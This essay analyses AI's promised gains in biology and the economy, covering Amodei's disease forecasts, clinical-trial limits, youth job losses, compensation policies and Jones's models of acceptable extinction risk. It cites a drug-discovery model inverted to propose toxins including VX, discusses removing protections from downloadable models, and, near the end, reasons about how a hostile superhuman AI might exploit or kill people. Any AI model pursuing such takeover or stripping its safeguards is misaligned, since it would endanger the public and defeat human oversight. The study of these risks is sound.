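In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) expects much more than today's tools can offer. His prediction assumes what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can direct laboratory equipment. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks of it as a virtual biologist that would choose questions, design experiments and invent new methods, as well as analyse data.

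He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. Examples include cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

Amodei argues that intelligence limits the rate of discovery. The same few researchers often make several breakthroughs, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many breakthroughs could also have come earlier. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

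He also names several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, good data are scarce, some biological systems are too complex to predict, and experiments often have to follow one another. Laws and ethics restrict what anyone can do to people, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Because of these limits, he doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one year.

Amodei argues that much of the delay in clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. Regulators can approve a drug sooner when its effect is large, as they did with COVID vaccines, which took about nine months. He thinks trials lasting about a year, with many running at once, would be fast enough for his prediction to come true. The results he considers possible include a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths and a doubling of the human lifespan.

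Some of his recent statements have been bolder, and others more careful. In September 2026, he said it was possible to cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years if AI is applied at every step of medical research, as the Chinese news site Sina reported in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) had covered his call for slower AI development. His statement about curing diseases was a response to a discovery by Claude, which Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) describes as a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes.

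If the discovery is confirmed, it is the kind of tool his argument relies on. The history of CRISPR suggests that the next steps could take more than a decade. Scientists turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023.

In November, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei went further in a video for investors. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* points out that the essay counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI and set different goals for each disease. For Alzheimer's, for instance, the essay predicted prevention but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. Amodei was more cautious after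 the share sale. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying, "At this point, all we have are early results," and reports that he said experiments and trials would still take time.

The November forecast is hard to reconcile with the usual timetable of seven years of trials and one year of review. On that timetable, a drug would have to enter phase 1 by late 2028 to be approved by November 2036. The COVID vaccines show that trials can move much faster, so *MIT Technology Review* goes too far in calling cures in that time impossible. But those trials gave an answer within months because they enrolled tens of thousands of people during a pandemic, when infections came quickly. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so trials of a treatment for it would probably take longer.

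### Slow cells, scarce data and long trials

McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, agrees with Amodei about the main obstacles but thinks Amodei says too little about the laboratory tools needed to overcome them. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. At that price, the 3,000 letters of DNA needed to test one designed protein of 1,000 amino acids cost about $300.

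AI could run more experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for each result, and unexpected problems can take months to solve. McCarty quotes a scientist whose team spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot would have to notice the oily residue in the dish to solve the same problem.

Better simulations could replace some experiments, but biologists don't yet understand cells well enough to build them. Hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, have no known function. Biologists often can't tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. Derek Lowe, who writes about the drug industry, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the existing data on cells so that AI can learn from it, or even whether that's possible.

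Data from people are even scarcer. Teslo argues that AI learns mostly from laboratory and animal experiments, and that most animal results don't carry over to humans. Better predictions of which drugs will work are supposed to speed up human trials, but AI needs more data from human trials before it can make them.

She also objects to Amodei's suggestion in an interview that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs, because a higher chance of success doesn't make a trial shorter. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests in rats predict unusually well whether an osteoporosis drug will work, and 84 percent of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58 percent for all diseases. But those trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break a bone. Only two osteoporosis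 drugs remain in late-stage development.

Teslo is right about the chance of success, but Amodei's point in his essay is about the size of the effect. Suppose 5 percent of untreated patients would break a bone during a trial. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect of a drug that prevents 30 percent of those fractures, researchers need about 3,800 people in each group. If the drug prevents 60 percent, they need about 800. Much better drugs would therefore make many trials smaller and some shorter.

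However, smaller trials provide less evidence about safety. If none of 800 patients on a drug has a particular serious side effect, its true rate could still be almost 0.4 percent, or one patient in 270. That would be far too weak a guarantee for a drug that millions of healthy people might take for decades to slow ageing. Amodei accepts that ageing is a hard case and hopes AI will produce better ways to predict long-term effects.

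### Reforms that would shorten trials

One reform is to use surrogate endpoints, which are measures that change sooner than the outcome patients care about. An osteoporosis trial, for example, could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo wants regulators to accept more high-quality surrogates, and describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as a surrogate endpoint. Different companies held parts of the necessary data, and no company had much reason to pay for a measure its competitors could use too.

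Cancer research shows that shorter trials can increase investment. The FDA relies on short-term surrogates in about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 study that Teslo cites found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research spending. It also estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

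Relying on a surrogate that doesn't predict the real outcome can harm patients. In a 1990 trial, fluoride greatly increased patients' spinal bone density but didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and other fractures became more common. Regulators can limit this risk by accepting a surrogate only after trials of several drugs have shown that it predicts the real outcome, and by requiring companies to keep following patients after approval. Surrogates also don't reveal rare side effects, so trials would still need many patients even if they were shorter.

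Australia has already made early trials quicker to start. Most need approval only from an ethics committee, whose experts review the science and the risks. The researchers then notify the national regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it. In the United States, phase 1 trials usually need clearance from both an ethics board and the FDA. Teslo proposes that the United States adopt the Australian approach for most ordinary drugs entering human trials. The FDA would keep its power to intervene and play a closer role for riskier treatments such as new gene therapies.

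This would take only months off a process that lasts more than a decade. The larger benefit would come from running more small human trials, which would give scientists and AI the data to choose better drugs for phase 2. Teslo's estimate that Australian trials start about twice as fast comes from informal interviews with industry leaders. Before other countries copy the system, researchers should compare start times and rates of serious harm in similar phase 1 trials in Australia and the United States.

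## What makes the gains broad and safe

A larger economy does not by itself help the translator who lost $3,000 a year when a shop owner switched to a free AI tool. How much other people gain from the switch also depends on what the tool costs and how hard businesses compete. The table leaves out the cost of running the AI.

| | AI company | Shop owner | Shop's customers | Translator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
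| One company sells the tool for $7,000 a year | +$7,000 | +$1,000 | $0 | −$3,000 | +$5,000 |
| Rival companies give the tool away | $0 | +$8,000 | $0 | −$3,000 | +$5,000 |
| Rival shops also cut their prices | $0 | $0 | +$8,000 | −$3,000 | +$5,000 |

### Who receives the income from AI

AI could push income toward the top row. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) points out in *AI and the Economy* that a model costs a great deal to develop but very little to supply to one more user. It can also improve with use, so a leading company's advantage may grow. Models that anyone can download limit that advantage, because a company that charges too much will lose customers to them.

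Customers may not get much of the savings soon. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms. Two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI in early 2026, and 31 percent of the users had already seen productivity gains. Firms expect larger gains and somewhat fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their own prices. If the firms are right, most of the early savings will go to their owners, their remaining staff or the AI companies.

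Gains that go to company owners go mostly to the rich. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of company shares. Workers as a group can even lose while the economy grows. If they receive $57 of every $100 of output and AI raises that $100 to $110, they are worse off once their share falls below about 52 percent (57 / 110).

### What has happened to young workers

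The clearest signs of job losses so far are among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

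Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Firms have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people rather than by cutting pay or dismissing staff.

French records show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), which the Banque de France published in October 2026, examined permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, young people now get about 75,000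 fewer permanent jobs a year in the exposed occupations. But they also leave such jobs less often, with endings down 23 percent.

Fewer departures help explain why a large fall in hiring has had so little effect on total employment. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, with 300 joining and 300 leaving each year. If hires fall by 28 percent and departures by 23 percent, 216 people join and 231 leave, so employment shrinks by only 15. Those who already have jobs barely notice, but 84 people who would have been hired a few years ago have to look elsewhere.

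By contrast, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study of household survey data, found weak job growth for young people whether or not AI could do much of their work. The only hint of an effect was in coding jobs, where employment grew among people aged 30 to 49 but stagnated among those under 30.

| | Ages | Measure | Change since November 2022 |
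|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | 22–25 | Employment, to June 2026 | −11% in more exposed jobs, +10% in less exposed |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, France | 21–29 | Permanent hires, to March 2026 | −28.3% in the most exposed jobs, −7.5% in the least |
| Mehdi and Frenette, Canada | 15–29 | Employment, to December 2025 | About +5%, with no significant difference by exposure |

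Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. The Canadian study includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants. It also groups retail salespeople with software engineers in its category of jobs that AI might replace, which could hide a fall confined to office work. The ADP sample has the opposite problem because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

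Canada's evidence isn't entirely reassuring either. The Bank of Canada finds that the risk of unemployment has risen since 2019 in occupations highly exposed to AI, mainly because unemployed people have more trouble getting hired. That rise began before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't explain all of it. *The Weakest Link*, from the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. But hiring can be weak for many reasons, and MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline.

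Remote work is the most serious rival explanation. A manager may be reluctant to train a beginner who is rarely in the office, and many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. Once they separate the two influences, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI largely disappears. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find their gap after allowing for remote work. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, and some of it appeared before ChatGPT, so they don't claim that AI caused it.

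The losses are largest where AI replaces tasks, so it is probably reducing junior hiring in some office jobs, but it may account for only part of the 19 percent. Women could also bear more of the burden. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that women hold nearly 63 percent of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs in France, compared with 49.5 percent of all jobs.

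### Ways to compensate people who lose

To compensate people who lose income because of AI, a government has to collect money from those who gain, find those who lose, and keep paying them for as long as the loss lasts. Finding them is harder when AI reduces hiring. A translator who loses a client can show what the client used to pay, but a graduate who never gets a first job has no previous wage to show.

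Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) suggests a version of each of the main policies. His company would pay some of the taxes he mentions, and it also benefits if the public is less afraid of AI. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) is less sure that AI will reduce employment overall, but its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) also calls for public help for workers who have to change occupation.

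One of Amodei's proposals is wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when somebody has to take a lower-paid job. A scheme covering half the loss would give the translator $1,500 a year, but it would not help the graduate. The United States has tried this for workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that eligible people returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the scheme paid for itself.

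Amodei also proposes training grants, though the results of training depend heavily on the programme. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that programmes that screen applicants and train them for specific industries raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. These programmes work by steering people into jobs that employers are trying to fill. If AI keeps changing which jobs those are, a course that takes two years to design and teach may prepare people for jobs that no longer exist.

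His proposed tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs fit the evidence less well. Few firms seem to be dismissing people because of AI, and employers who expect to lose the tax break if they later cut staff may hire even more cautiously now. A tax break for hiring people into their first job would better target those who seem to be losing out.

If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei favours paying many people a long-term income, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of GDP. If the government collected a fifth of the extra output from AI, AI would have to raise GDP by about half to cover the cost. A gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, which is Aghion and Bunel's main estimate, would fund about $135 a month per adult.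 A full basic income would therefore be affordable only with the fast growth Amodei expects, but smaller payments to people who have lost work would be affordable much sooner.

Shared ownership would give everyone a direct share of profits. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, and the United States already offers a small version, a $1,000 investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grows by 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. The accounts would have to be many times larger to replace a meaningful part of a wage. Their advantage is that when profits take a larger share of income and wages suffer, the accounts rise in value.

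None of these policies works well across borders. Suppose a French insurer replaces 50 clerks with an American AI service. France pays the unemployment benefits, while much of the profit goes to a company that pays most of its taxes elsewhere. France could tax the use of AI instead, but that would also raise the price of AI for French patients, schools and small firms.

### Access for poorer countries and clinics

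The problem is worse for countries that have no large AI companies and little money for benefits. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Workers in poorer countries do much of the insecure work of preparing data, while a few companies in richer countries capture most of the value. They also warn that models trained on Western data may serve other languages and cultures badly.

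Computing power is very unevenly spread. In 2025, researchers at Oxford found data centres specialised for AI in only about 30 countries. A country without one can still use AI over the internet, but it depends on foreign companies' prices and rules, and on other governments continuing to allow the service. Lack of electricity is a more basic obstacle, and the World Bank estimates that nearly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa live without power.

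Cheap models have narrowed the gap considerably. Penda's clinics in Nairobi needed no data centre of their own to use GPT-4o, which cost about four cents a patient. Hospitals with a poor connection or strict privacy rules can download a model and run it on their own machines. Anyone with internet access can look up AlphaFold's predicted protein structures for free, so a scientist in Kampala can start from the same ones as a scientist in Boston.

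The remaining shortages are harder to fix with software. Penda's clinicians already typed their notes into a computer, but many clinics keep records on paper, where AI can't check them. The World Health Organization projects a worldwide shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mostly in poorer countries. AI may let a nurse handle cases that used to need a doctor, but someone still has to examine the patient, and the clinic still needs the medicine.

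### Power grids and local votes

Even rich countries may struggle to supply enough electricity. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects this to roughly double by 2030. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, so developers won't build all of them. If computing stays scarce, it will cost more, and the users who can pay least will be the first to go without.

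Many communities don't want data centres. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict building them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* describes the results, and Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* found only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

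These votes test, on a small scale, whether people who could be compensated actually are. A data centre may serve users all over the world, while one town bears the noise and the higher power bills. If 10,000 households each paid $10 more a month for power, the total would be $1.2 million a year, which the owner of a project worth billions could easily cover. A vote lets the town insist on that compensation. Amodei agrees that AI companies should pay for such increases, and says Anthropic has pledged to do so.

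He also thinks the hostility comes largely from wider fears about AI and the economy. That may be true of some voters, but it's a convenient view for a company that needs more data centres. A rebate on electricity bills does nothing about a falling water table, and residents who have thought about the offer may reasonably refuse it.

### Why harm can arrive before the large gains

Jones argues that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may speed up the risks. The bridge-design formula shows how lopsided the effects can be. Even infinitely productive software would raise US output by only about 2 percent. Now suppose an attack makes all software 100 times less productive:

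1 / (0.02/0.01 + 0.98) = 0.34

Output falls by two thirds, even though the damaged step accounts for only 2 percent of costs. This assumes people can move freely to that step, and if nobody could, output would fall by 99 percent. Real firms have backups and can work on paper for a while, so a short attack would do much less damage. These substitutes would help less the longer the attack lasted.

The large gains come only after AI takes over the last few tasks, but serious harm may require only one skill. In Jones's example, AI that is superhuman at software engineering lets a criminal attack the financial system or a virology lab years before robots can rewire a house.

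Defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Whether they stay ahead of attackers depends partly on who gets the best models first and partly on how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies install the repairs. An AI can write a fix in minutes, but a hospital computer that nobody has updated in six years stays vulnerable until someone installs the fix.

Amodei proposes testing the most powerful models before release, much as governments test aircraft. An independent body would check each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Until recently he favoured only requiring companies to disclose their own tests, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He now thinks the risks are clear enough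 for binding rules.

### Medicines, pathogens and vetted researchers

In biology, safety rules can't simply separate good uses of AI from bad ones. A program that predicts which molecules are toxic helps chemists avoid them but can also help someone find them. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-discovery program to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers didn't make any of them.

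The same overlap exists for pathogens, the viruses and microbes that cause disease. Knowing how a virus escapes the immune system helps in designing a vaccine, but it could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. Turning a design into a weapon takes materials and practical laboratory skill, which gives some protection against misuse. AI that guided a beginner through the laboratory work would remove some of that protection.

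Anthropic's solution is to offer one model in two versions. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Without such an exception, most of the people a safeguard stops would be harmless. Suppose users ask a model a million biology questions, and 100 of them come from people planning harm. A filter that blocks 95 percent of those 100 and 1 percent of the rest would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. More than 99 percent of the blocked questions would be legitimate, even though the filter is rarely wrong about any given question.

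If each mistake took up 15 minutes of a scientist's time, the total would be 2,500 hours, a little over one person's working year. That seems a small loss for stopping even one serious attack, but the mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly. A team working on an Ebola vaccine could trigger the filter every day, while a student revising for an exam might never trigger it. The limits therefore most affect research into the most dangerous diseases, where AI's help could be most valuable.

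Vetted access removes much of this burden for researchers who get it. A large university can prove who its scientists are, but a new company or a laboratory in a country the AI developer knows little about may wait longer for approval or not get it. Developers could reduce the problem by accepting checks from national health agencies, and by publishing how long approval takes and how often their filters block legitimate work. They would still have to watch for stolen accounts, which vetting doesn't prevent.

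These safeguards also work only for a limited time, because people who download a model can remove its protections, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind the leading ones. Restricting the leading models gives vaccine makers and laboratories that sell DNA time to prepare, but this helps only if they use that time.

### The objection that more output is the wrong aim

O'Neill and colleagues think building AI for the sake of growth is the deeper mistake. They belong to the post-growth school, which criticises rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. It argues that economic activity uses a lot of energy and materials, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have what they need, and that growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI developed in an economy that pursues endless growth is likely to pursue it too,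 at the expense of people and nature.

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that greater efficiency will solve the environmental problem, because of the rebound effect. If each AI answer takes half as much electricity but people ask for four times as many, total use doubles. They would cap the use of resources, treat AI as a shared resource, and favour tools that people control rather than agents that act alone.

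The environmental reason is the strongest of the three, but an economy could still grow under a cap on resources by producing better medicines or software with the same materials. The slowdown in rich countries is a weaker reason, since AI might bring faster growth. The claim about wellbeing is disputed. In *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found no income above which people's satisfaction with their lives stops rising. They did find that satisfaction rises with the percentage change in income, so an extra $1,000 does much less for a rich person than for a poor one.

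The case for growth is much stronger in poor countries. In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston compared income and life expectancy across countries. Among the poorest, a little more income went with many more years of life, but among the richest it made almost no difference. Extra income in a poor country can pay for food, clean water and vaccines. Post-growth scholars can accept this, because they direct their criticism at wealthy countries. It is harder to say whether poor countries need rich ones to keep growing.

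But Preston also estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the increase in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the increase came from changes that helped people live longer at any given level of national income, such as better medicines and ways of controlling disease. Poor countries can therefore gain a great deal without first becoming rich, though rich countries paid for the laboratories that produced many of those medicines. An AI-designed malaria drug could lengthen lives in Malawi even if incomes there stayed the same, provided clinics could afford the drug and had staff to give it.

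## How much catastrophic risk the gains could justify

People accept some risk of death for other benefits whenever they have surgery or drive to work. Advanced AI could bring higher incomes and longer lives but might also kill everyone. In *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of his 2023 working paper, Jones (2024) uses standard economic tools to analyze how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for those benefits. He assumes the growth rates and the risks, so his results show what the acceptable risk depends on but don't measure how dangerous AI is.

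### When to stop

Jones first imagines that people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year they run it raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance, called the hazard, of a catastrophe that kills everyone. When people switch the AI off, the growth and the risk both end, and they keep the consumption they have reached.

One more year of AI adds a tenth of a year's consumption to every future year. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, each worth six years of consumption at today's values. The expected loss is 0.06 for every future year and the gain is 0.10, so the extra year is worth the risk. In general, people should continue as long as

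*v*(*c*) < *g* / δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, *g* is the growth rate and δ (delta) is the hazard. The right side is 10 here. The left side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, so they should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, or gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. Economists call a gamma of 1 log utility, because wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption.

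| Gamma | Best time to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average. It reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's average. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is *e*^−0.4, or 67 percent. With a gamma of 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent.

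If the hazard is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever their gamma. The break-even hazard is about 1.7 percent a year (10/6). Jones says he made up both hazards, and nobody can estimate the real one to within a factor of two. The rule is therefore much more useful for seeing what matters than for deciding whether to continue.

### Why even infinite income is worth little risk

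In Jones's second model, growth compounds over time, and the only danger is a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI. With AI, it grows by 10 percent a year or, in the most extreme case, immediately becomes infinite. Jones then calculates the highest risk at which using AI is still better than not using it.

With a gamma of 2, the wellbeing from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average. Wellbeing is 6 at today's average, 6.5 at twice that and 6.9 at ten times, but it never reaches 7, which economists call bounded utility. However rich people become, a year of life is less than a sixth better than an average year now, while extinction removes all of that year's wellbeing.

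| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With log utility or anything less curved, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to doubt that log utility works for such extreme choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that a planner acting for everyone would tolerate little extinction risk unless utility is unbounded. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, that planner might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work.

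A gamma of 2 may be too cautious. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 1.5 as a central estimate from the economics literature. Jones doesn't report results for 1.5, but his formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10 percent for fast growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption.

The upper limit on wellbeing may also be too low. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension* cites an argument by Trammell that new products can raise it. A billionaire in 1900 could not buy penicillin, so money alone could not have given them the best life possible today. If AI raised the limit by inventing things nobody can buy now, its economic benefits would justify more risk than the table shows.

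### What longer lives change

The limit doesn't apply to medical gains, because a year of life saved by a new drug is the same kind of good as a year lost in a catastrophe. Jones (2025) makes this comparison in slides for a talk: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

His calculation adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live and gives less weight to later years. With a gamma of 2, and today's population counted as 1, the total is

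welfare = 7 / (0.01 + *m*) − 1 / (0.01 + *m* + *g*)

where *m* is the mortality rate and *g* is the growth rate. The 0.01 is the discount rate, which sets how much less later years count, after subtracting the birth rate. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had unlimited consumption, and the second subtracts what they lose because consumption is limited.

| | Mortality | Growth | Welfare |
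|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 2% | 350 − 25 = 325 |
| AI brings growth only | 1% | 10% | 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 |
| AI brings growth and halves mortality | 0.5% | 10% | 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0 |

The highest acceptable risk is the level at which expected welfare with AI equals welfare without it. If AI only raises growth, that risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves mortality, the risk is 1 − 325/458.0, or 29 percent.

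Nearly all of the increase comes from the first term. At 1 percent mortality, discounted years of life add up to 50 for each person alive today (1/0.02). At 0.5 percent they add up to 66.7 (1/0.015), and a 25 percent chance of losing everything lowers the expected total back to 50. The acceptable risk is therefore above 25 percent in every case with halved mortality, even when gamma is 3.

### If safer AI could bring the same medicine

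The 29 percent figure assumes that people who turn down the risky AI get no medical progress. Jones doesn't consider what happens if they do get some, but his formula can be used to calculate it. Suppose safer AI could also halve mortality, while growth stayed at 2 percent. Welfare without the risky step would then be 466.7 − 28.6, or 438.1. The risky step would still raise welfare to 458.0 by adding faster growth, but the acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 438.1/458.0, or 4.3 percent.

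| Mortality without the risky step | Welfare without it | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no improvement) | 325 | 29.0% |
| 0.75% | 373.3 | 18.5% |
| 0.5% | 438.1 | 4.3% |

If safer AI also raised growth to 5 percent, the acceptable risk would fall to about 1.5 percent. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medical gains that safer AI could not bring. A cure for cancer, for example, would not justify building a dangerous system if a safer one would also find it.

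Nobody knows how much of the medical gain safer AI could deliver. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold already help, but the progress Amodei forecasts depends on AI that works on its own, which is much closer to the systems people worry about. But experiments and trials are slow, which would give safer tools time to catch up.

### How much longer people would live

Halving mortality doubles life expectancy in Jones's model, but only because he assumes that the death rate is the same at every age. In reality, the adult death rate roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, an 80-year-old would be about as likely to die as a 72-year-old is now, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. Curing cancer and heart disease, which together cause about 40 percent of American deaths, would add somewhat less.

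The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much AI raises life expectancy. In a simpler example without discounting, Jones calculates that doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50 percent. By the same arithmetic, raising it from 79 years to 87 would justify about 9 percent (1 − 79/87). Doubling it would require AI to slow ageing itself, an effect that is especially hard to test in short trials.

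### What counts as a catastrophe, and who decides

Jones gives death a value of zero and assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) questions whether even a hostile AI far more capable than people would kill everyone. An AI that wanted what people produce would get more over time by taking part of it than by killing them, much as a selfish ruler taxes farmers instead of killing them. Thompson expects the worst outcome only if people can't punish the AI, can't flee to a rival system, and face an AI that cares little about the future. The argument depends on people producing something the AI wants. If machines did every task better, the land and energy people use might be worth more to the AI than their work.

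The model also treats the certain death of a tenth of humanity and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, but Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The table uses his formula to show how much these judgments matter when gamma is 2. Only the middle row is his own result.

| Value placed on a catastrophe | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved |
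|---|---|---|
| People keep half of today's welfare | 9.3% | 45% |
| Everyone dies, and it counts like ordinary deaths | 4.9% | 29% |
| Everyone dies, and it counts as twice as bad | 2.5% | 17% |

All these figures assume that a single planner chooses for everyone, but people would choose differently for themselves. With a gamma of 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. Under the simple stopping rule, they would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year in return for 10 percent growth. For someone who consumes twice the average, the value is 13 and the limit is about 0.8 percent. Poorer people therefore have more reason to accept the risk, but only if growth raises their own consumption.

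No such planner exists, and competing developers make many of the decisions. A developer's owners would receive much of the profit from success, while people who never bought the product would share the danger. A developer could therefore find a risk worth taking even when the public would be better off if it didn't take that risk.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Many philosophers think the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all future generations. Jones tests this view by lowering the discount rate, so later lives count for more. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, the acceptable risk with a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. It approaches zero as discounting disappears, because people would be risking an almost endless future for a limited improvement.

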